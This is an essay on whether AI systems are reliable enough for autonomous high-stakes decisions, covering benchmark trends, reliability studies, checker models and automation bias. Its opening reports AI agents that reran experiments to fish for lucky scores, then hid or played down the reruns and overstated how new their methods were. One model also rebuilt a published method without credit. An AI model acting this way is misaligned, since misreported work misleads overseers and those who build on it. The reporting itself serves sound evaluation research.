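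On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times the figure was only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky scores, and the transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. If chance moves scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is.

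Both write-ups also described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. For anyone deciding what to delegate, the overstatement is worse than the low score, because a failure that looks like a success wastes computing time and can also mislead everyone who builds on it.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out after the SDPO paper, which was probably in their training data. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

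This test had a numerical score, which suggests that a checkable goal is not enough. A model that can check a line of a proof in seconds gets far more practice than one that must use part of a fixed budget on every noisy experiment. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a successful human paper, and most human ideas for new training methods fail too. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

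Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI judgment lags but is improving. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies, but grants that agents make progress on research tasks with easily verified results. According to a November 2026 article by Infobae, pretraining researchers at OpenAI credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, one researcher said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had identified key insights, and another said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The article also reports complaints that agents lack "research taste". Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

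One of the OpenAI researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that experience quickly disproved many prominent claims about what AI could not do, and argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. Premise 4 would therefore be weak if it claimed that machines cannot have judgment. It is stronger as a claim about timing, because developers have a fast way to improve AI's mathematical ability but only slower, less certain ways to improve its judgment.

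### Which high-stakes decisions are checkable?

High-stakes decisions vary a great deal in how soon anyone can find out whether they were right.

| Decision | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does this drug have a known interaction with another on the patient's list? | A database of interactions | Before the patient takes it |
| Does this software patch close the security hole without breaking the program? | Tests of the patched program | Usually within minutes or hours |
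| Is this shadow on a scan cancer? | A biopsy or later scans | Days to months |
| Should this frail patient take a drug that prevents strokes but can cause bleeding? | Results from many similar patients | Years, and never for certain in one patient |
| Is the person in this drone's camera a combatant? | An investigation, if anyone holds one | Perhaps never |

The first two decisions are the most like mathematics because they can be checked before any harm occurs. For the scan, the check comes too late to prevent today's mistake, but a developer can still use such checks to train a model on thousands of old scans with biopsy results. Being able to check answers in training is therefore a separate advantage from being able to check them at the moment of decision.

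Even a lot of data may not be enough to decide whether the frail patient should take the drug. A trial can show that, on average, the drug prevents more strokes than it causes serious bleeds. But that average doesn't show how much this patient fears a stroke compared with a bleed, or whether the trial included anyone who falls as often as she does. In the drone case, there may be no reliable answers to train on, and the people who could supply them may be dead.

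Most roles contain both kinds of decision. Renewing a prescription involves looking up drug interactions, which software should do extremely well. It may also involve deciding whether a patient's new tiredness is a side effect, a sign of another illness or the result of a bad week. A company could test its software on 10,000 interactions and report excellent accuracy without testing that judgment. Checks can also be incomplete. A patch can pass every test and still break a function the tests don't cover, so even the checks in the second row of the table are less secure than a proof in Lean.

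This suggests delegating part of a job. Software could renew a prescription on its own when the patient's record is complete and nothing has changed, and pass the tired patient to a doctor. But the software would have to judge that the tiredness matters, and in Guo and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 seldom asked for help when it should have.

### How well people judge with slow feedback

Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people are bad at this too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that it deserves trust only when a field has stable patterns and people have had a chance to learn them through practice with feedback. Confidence is no guide, since people can feel sure when neither condition is met. In a later book, Kahneman contrasts anesthesiologists, who soon see the effect of a dose, with radiologists,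 who may never find out whether a diagnosis was right.

In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas or other mechanical rules. Many of the rules were far simpler than a neural network. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were clearly better in only 6% to 16%.

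This is a serious problem for anyone who defends premise 2 by listing AI's bad judgments, because the human who would decide instead may also have a high error rate if they get little feedback. A doctor in that position can repeat the same mistake for twenty years.

But the formulas were tested on questions with known outcomes, because researchers needed those outcomes to score both sides. Their success supports using AI where the results eventually become known, such as predicting which patients will return to the hospital within a month. It offers much less support for letting a language model decide what to do about an unusual patient, where there is no record of right answers. A formula also applies the same rule each time and produces no claims about its own success, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's experiment.

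Where nobody records outcomes, there is little reason to trust either the doctor or the software, and the comparison that premise 2 depends on is missing. A hospital could start making this comparison by having both assess the same cases independently, recording each answer before anyone knows the result, and following the patients long enough to see which was right. For a decision about strokes and bleeding, that could take longer than the near term.

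## Whether scaling has made AI more reliable

The argument that scaling will make AI reliable works only if error rates on delegated work fall far enough by about the end of 2029. METR's time horizons suggest that error rates are falling very quickly. Yet a Princeton study of AI agents found that two years of new models had brought only small gains in reliability. Both findings can be right, because the two groups measured different things.

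### The trend in time horizons

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

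Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In mid-January 2026, when the best measured model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, did not take the 12-hour figure literally because it was based on so few long tasks.

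METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates. This matters because a longer 50% horizon is not much use in a high-stakes role unless the horizons at higher success rates also lengthen. The 80% horizon doubled about four times in little more than a year. It was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

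If the horizons at every success rate double together, errors on a task of fixed length must become rarer. Under a constant hazard, the chance of failing a short task of length t is roughly 0.69 × t/T50, so each doubling of the horizon halves it. Under the Weibull curve with k at 0.6, each doubling cuts it by about a third. If agents now fail a short task once in 100 attempts, then after another year of growth at the current pace they would fail it once in 1,000 attempts under a constant hazard, or once in 400 under the Weibull curve. Reliability would improve as a by-product of capability, as the scaling reply predicts.

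### How long until 99%?

Suppose the success curve keeps its shape and simply moves toward longer tasks as models improve. The 99% horizon will then at some point reach the length that the 50% horizon has today. The wait is

wait = d × log₂(T50 / T99)

where d is the doubling time, and T50 and T99 are today's 50% and 99% horizons. Under a constant hazard, T50 is about 69 times T99, so the 99% horizon needs 6.1 doublings, or 22 months. Under the Weibull curve, T50 is about 1,160 times T99. That takes 10.2 doublings, or 37 months.

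The table gives the same calculation for other success rates, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Success rate | Wait under a constant hazard | Wait under the Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 10 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 37 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 57 months |
| 99.999% | 58 months | 96 months |

Starting from December 2026, the constant-hazard curve reaches 99% reliability in October 2028, and the Weibull curve reaches it in January 2030, just after the near term. Each additional nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes another 12 months under the constant hazard and 20 under the Weibull.

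All of these figures are extrapolations. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and if agents have an error floor, they may never reach the higher success rates. The doubling time is also uncertain. Using METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days, the wait for 99% would be 18 to 26 months under a constant hazard and 30 to 44 months under the Weibull.

Most high-stakes decisions take much less than 16 hours, but they also require far more than 99% reliability. Suppose checking a prescription is as hard for an AI as a five-minute programming task, and the role can tolerate one error in 100,000, as in the example of the $2 million injury. An agent that now has a 50% horizon of 16 hours would need 31 more months of horizon growth to reach that reliability under a constant hazard, and 69 months under the Weibull. Whether the software will be ready in the near term therefore depends on which curve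 is right, and METR's data are not enough to determine that.

### How firm the trend is

METR treats its average human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a task looks shorter than it is when only the people who finished it are counted. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

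ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose quick times would make the longest tasks look too short and so make growth in the horizon look slower than it is.

The choice of tasks has affected METR's estimates more than the statistical methods have. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

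Some doublings are also easier than others. Because difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, Fithian calculates that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than making the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models made most of the easy gains between GPT-4o, with a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about an hour. A growth rate measured from 2024 therefore includes some unusually easy doublings.

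None of these checks shows that the curve keeps its shape, and METR's own estimates give some reason to doubt that it does. The 50% horizon was about four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but about ten times for Opus 4.6. When METR altered the results for Opus 4.6, it found that a few failures on easy tasks may account for much of that difference.

### Fifteen models, tested for reliability

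Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton directly tested the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

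Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice for models that allowed it. Results still varied, partly because computers handling many requests at once do not always round numbers the same way.

The researchers then changed the conditions in three separate tests. In the first, GPT-4o reworded each instruction in five ways without altering its meaning. In the second, tools and log-ins failed with a probability of 20%, and in the third, the data the tools returned had different names and formats. The researchers scored robustness as accuracy under the new conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. Each agent also rated its own confidence after finishing, and a language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

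Their consistency score comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) for a task with success rate p. This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With only five attempts, chance can inflate an agent's score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score zero but will average 0.2.

Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are more structured, which may make it easier to behave the same way every time.

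The average conceals some progress. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were low or moderate in severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers exclude rule-breaking from the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster, but this also leaves one of the main improvements out of the headline result.

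Most models were robust to broken tools and changed formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models were modestly better at this. Oddly, an agent that can work around a failed database query may do worse when a customer asks to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is a milder form of the brittleness seen with the altered medical questions.

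Consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from one attempt to the next. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it fell in some of the newest models.

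Twenty-six airline tasks and 165 general ones are a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine or weapons, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. A better scaffold might retry more sensibly or check its own work. Another AI model judged the rule violations, and it can make mistakes. The newest models in the study predate GPT-6 Astra.

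Faulty tests can also make agents look less reliable than they are. Calibration was much better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the original 50. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain why it was low.

### How an agent can improve without becoming more consistent

Low consistency does not contradict METR's finding that agents are getting better. Suppose an old agent solves 20 out of 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 80. It succeeds 20% of the time, and its consistency score is a perfect 1. A newer agent solves 60 tasks every time, including the original 20, solves another 30 half the time, and never solves the last 10. The newer agent does at least as well on every task and succeeds 75% of the time, but its consistency score is only 0.7.

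Hard benchmarks contain many tasks that smaller models never solve and larger models solve only sometimes, so the consistency score can stay flat or fall with scale even as errors become rarer. The success rate matters more than the consistency score for premise 2, which concerns how many errors are acceptable in a role.

Consistency still makes an agent easier to test. One trial of each task shows exactly what the old agent can do. If a hospital tests the newer agent once on each task, it will see about 15 of the 30 uncertain tasks succeed, and may wrongly conclude that it can trust the agent with those 15.

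Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability has not made reliability redundant, because current models are still far from error-free on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, but they expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models are nearly perfect, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

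That reply is convincing for open-ended work, but less so for a narrow job. Benchmarks get harder because researchers want to challenge the latest models, whereas renewing a blood pressure prescription is about as hard as it was last year. On a fixed job, accuracy could approach 100%, which would make consistency high too. An agent that succeeds at least 99% of the time on every kind of case has a consistency score of at least 0.96. It may still fail without warning up to 1% of the time, and the harm from those failures depends on the role.

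### Success rates inside OpenAI

Success rates have risen quickly on the work that OpenAI researchers delegate to coding agents. Between March and October 2026, they rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to serve models to users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete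 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

These rates may still overstate the agents' reliability. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's earlier data, from September, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI points out that the September success charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

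The March and October figures also allow a rough test of whether the success curve keeps its shape. METR's formula can be fitted to each month's two success rates by placing the tasks in the middle of their range, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then increases more than two and a half times, from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The slope, β, drops from 1 to 0.66, so the curve has become flatter.

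Two points a month are too few to establish this, and both lie well above the 80% horizons they imply. But if the curve is flattening on everyday work, progress is slower at high success rates than at lower ones, and the waits in the table are too short.

### Naam's argument from real work

Naam reaches a similar result from the more detailed data. He estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which fall 33 and 41 times short of the benchmark trend. He argues that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

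Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. This slower growth matters more for the near term than the size of the gap, because the delay will keep getting longer if it continues.

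Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is used to measure tasks. METR uses times from skilled people who are new to the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. A specialist who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by how long their own specialists would need, this difference alone could shrink the gaps to about three and four times.

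METR's self-contained tasks are also tidier than real work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. This could plausibly explain the remaining gap, but the lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who wants to delegate a messy job.

Changes in what people delegate are harder to allow for. Suppose researchers at first split agents' work equally between monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. The average success rate is 52%. If the researchers grow more ambitious and make serving code 80% of the mix, the average falls to 36%, even though the agents are as good as before. The average can also rise without the agents improving, if researchers learn which jobs agents are good at and stop giving them the others. OpenAI's success rates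 could therefore understate or overstate the improvement in the models.

The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is also uncertain. METR cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Naam estimates the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents from a general capability index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The result is roughly nine hours. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 33 times shorter than that estimate, but 15 times shorter than the four hours for Mythos Preview, an older model.

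Naam's evidence for slow growth is five months of data from one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time. His evidence about the present level is much stronger. The companies that build these agents, whose staff know them best, get 80% success only on jobs that take several minutes. A benchmark horizon measured in hours is no reason for a hospital that wants 99.9% success to expect better results.

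### Joining neural networks to explicit logic

Some critics think scaling will never make neural networks reliable enough and that a different design is needed. Gary Marcus has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. The network handles messy input such as images and ordinary language, and the rules ensure that certain conclusions always follow or that certain actions never happen.

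AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combines a logical engine with a language model to prove theorems in geometry. The engine first derives everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the language model suggests something to add, such as a new point or line, and the engine tries again. The language model can make useless suggestions, but it cannot introduce a false step into the proof, because only the engine draws conclusions. The engine alone solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems, and the combination solved 25.

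In a prescription system, the logical part could block any renewal that breaks a written rule, such as one against combining two specific drugs. Unlike an instruction in a context window, this rule would survive compaction. If 1% of the network's decisions would cause harm and written rules catch 70% of those, the rate of harmful decisions falls to 0.3%. To cut the original 1% a hundredfold, the rules would have to catch 99% of harmful decisions, including ones nobody had foreseen. The rules also depend on correct input. If the network misjudges from an old record that the patient has stopped taking a drug, a rule about that drug won't block a dangerous combination.

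Supporters of scaling reply that people have tried building human knowledge into AI systems many times. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken such systems in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Olympiad mathematics soon became another example. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry, which both relied on formal logic, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini solved five of that year's six problems while working entirely in ordinary language.

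Formal logic returned in November 2026 with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported. Marcus counts tools like Lean as evidence for hybrid systems. Supporters of scaling can answer that a general model learned to use the tool, so nobody had to build logic into the network. Premise 4 does not depend on who is right, because if language models with logical tools become reliable enough by 2029, the faults will be gone whatever people call the design.

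The Princeton results suggest that deliberate effort matters whichever design developers choose. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers trained for them, though the companies disclose too little about training to confirm this. Consistency and discrimination may have lagged because developers focused on them less, or because they are harder to improve. If the first explanation is right, rapid near-term progress is more likely than the past two years suggest.

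## Catching errors before they cause harm

A system that makes too many errors can still do dependable work if something catches them before they take effect. According to premise 3 of the argument against autonomy, people and technical safeguards will not catch enough of them. How true this is depends on who or what checks the work.

### Handing doubtful cases to people

Suppose a hospital's AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. It gives each answer a confidence score, and the hospital sends the 200 lowest-scoring answers to its doctors and lets the system act alone on the other 800. If the 200 contain 40 of the errors, only 10 remain among the automated cases, an error rate of 1.25%. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 200 contain only about a fifth of the errors, or 10. About 40 then remain among the automated cases, where the error rate is still about 5%.

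Confidence scores can be accurate overall without helping to identify which answers are wrong. A system that reports 95% confidence in every answer, and is right 95% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But all 1,000 cases have the same score, so the hospital has no basis for choosing which 200 to send. It needs scores that discriminate between right and wrong answers. Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for uninformative scores. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *New Paper* that most models they tested discriminated no better than chance on one benchmark.

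Good discrimination on average may not be enough either, because some errors score as high as right answers. Suppose this is true of 5 of the 50 errors. Automating fewer cases then removes these errors and right answers at the same rate, so about 0.5% of the automated cases (5 in 955) will be wrong however many the doctors take. No cutoff is safe for a role that allows only one error in 1,000. Brittle systems are prone to such errors. KataGo, for example, rated its chance of winning above 99% shortly before losing its ring of stones.

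A hospital can put the same question to a model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning, instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes several methods of this kind. Like retrying, these methods work only against random errors.

Doctors also make errors, and the cases they receive are probably harder than average. If they correct only 30 of the 40 errors, 10 remain. Adding the 10 automated errors brings the total to 20 in 1,000 cases, or 2%.

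### A second model as checker

A hospital could instead run two models on every case, act automatically when they agree, and call a doctor when they don't. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). When errors overlap, the formula is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, both models are wrong on 2.6% of cases, ten times as many as under independence. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the figure, to 0.7%.

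An error gets past the check only if both models give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often that happens. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

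If the 60% figure held for the hospital's two models, with a correlation of 0.5, they would agree on a wrong answer in about 1.6% of cases. That is about a third of the original 5%, so the second model is worth having, but if the models were independent, the rate would be below 0.1%. The benefit is smaller for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to renew a prescription, because there is only one possible wrong answer and every shared error gets through.

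Kim and colleagues found that models' errors overlapped more when the models shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models' errors also overlapped more, even when the models shared neither. This is a problem for anyone who expects scaling to improve the checker along with the system it checks. But part of the overlap may come from the tests. If an answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and this should happen most often to the best models.

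A related problem is that a model can misjudge other models when it grades their work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions where its own answer was wrong. A company that uses a cheap model to check an expensive one should expect it to underrate the expensive model.

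Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs would suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations. That is only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote can get these problems right, because a vote has to pick one of the models' answers. A system that can refer problems to a person may still catch these errors if the models disagree by giving different wrong answers.

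Software engineers have long known about shared errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, testing 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

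Voting still cut failures to about a third. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while three programs voting together failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios did not fail at all. But the theory behind redundancy assumes that programs fail independently. If three programs had done so at the average rate, a majority would have been wrong on fewer than one input in a million.

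*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that, across twelve models and 224 programming problems, voting achieved less than half the improvement it would have if the models' errors were independent. No group of models beat the best single one. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. A second copy of a model told to "be critical" is therefore likely to be a weaker check than another company's model.

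### Exact checks

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an accepted proof is valid however unreliable the model that wrote it. A program that compares a dose with a fixed maximum is a much simpler check of the same kind. When an exact check covers everything that matters, the model's error rate affects only how many attempts it needs.

Tests are weaker because they cover only the inputs tried. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment had passed 200 random tests before the main trial, but many failed later. A program that fails on 387 inputs in a million still has a 93% chance of passing 200 such tests.

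Even a complete check compares the work with a specification, and the specification can be wrong. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every prime above 2, but mistypes a condition so that no number satisfies it. Lean will accept a proof of the resulting statement, because anything is true of every member of an empty set. Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, though not every line of the computer-checked proof.

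Specifications for practical work are harder to get right. For example, a rule might forbid software from renewing any drug that interacts with another on the patient's list. The software would still follow this rule if it refused every renewal, or if it renewed a drug that interacts with an over-the-counter medicine missing from the list.

Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures in their experiment to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Agents from different companies misread the same passages. The researchers also judged every program against one they had written, so some "failures" on ambiguous passages could be reasonable readings. Generating more programs from the same specification cannot resolve what its author meant.

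Nobody can write a specification for decisions such as whether a frail patient should take a drug that can cause bleeding, and the remaining safeguard is usually a person.

### Reviewers who accept too much

People who review a machine's advice often accept it too readily, a tendency that researchers first described in aviation and call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports the results of one of the clearest medical experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

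| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment does not show how often this happens in a clinic. No patient's health was at stake, and false suggestions were far more common than they would be in a product a hospital would buy. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but they might be harder to notice, because a radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions has little reason to expect a wrong one.

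Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, while doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

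That average covers all six cases. If the errors caused no loss in the three cases with good advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. Participants didn't have to use the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so its results don't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

Reviewing an AI's answers can make doctors more accurate overall while also leading them into errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors on multiple-choice dermatology questions. Each doctor answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA, and could change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

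The same figures look different if the doctors are there to check CORA. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), which is more often than the doctors were with its help, so they would have scored higher on this test by accepting all of its answers. They corrected about a third of its errors (31 of 92), but settled on a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that it got right.

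Multiple-choice questions favor the AI, since there is no patient to examine and every fact is on the page. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes randomized trials that had similar results. In one from 2026, doctors with AI diagnosed written cases better than doctors with conventional resources, but were not clearly better than the AI alone. This kind of review may still prevent a particular disaster, but on average it removes few errors, and it is worth little under the cost rule for review.

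CORA's mistakes seemed more persuasive when its citations appeared to support them. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had initially been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with apparent support may have been more plausible to begin with. In an earlier experiment, also summarized in *AI Consilium*, visual explanations did not protect doctors from biased AI advice.

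Some reviewers do much better. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings of lung tissue with an AI system's help. The system was wrong in 120 of those readings and misled the pathologist in 12 of the 120. One likely reason is that the pathologists could see the tissue and form their own view. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a case has much less information for spotting a mistake.

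Better warnings may help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw a traffic light beside each recommendation, based on accuracy ratings from three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. The trial may overstate the benefit, because the three models would probably detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors they tend to make themselves.

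Warnings also lose credibility as the system improves. Suppose a checking model flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct answers. If the system errs on 5% of cases, the checker raises 135 alarms per 1,000 cases, of which 40 are genuine. If the system improves until it errs on only 0.1% of cases, the checker still raises about 100 alarms, of which fewer than one is genuine on average. A reviewer who learns from experience to take the alarms less seriously will be right almost every time.

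An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they find. Airports do this by adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of luggage.

### More work than people can review

Careful review takes time, and AI can produce work faster than an organization can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, proposed code changes had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

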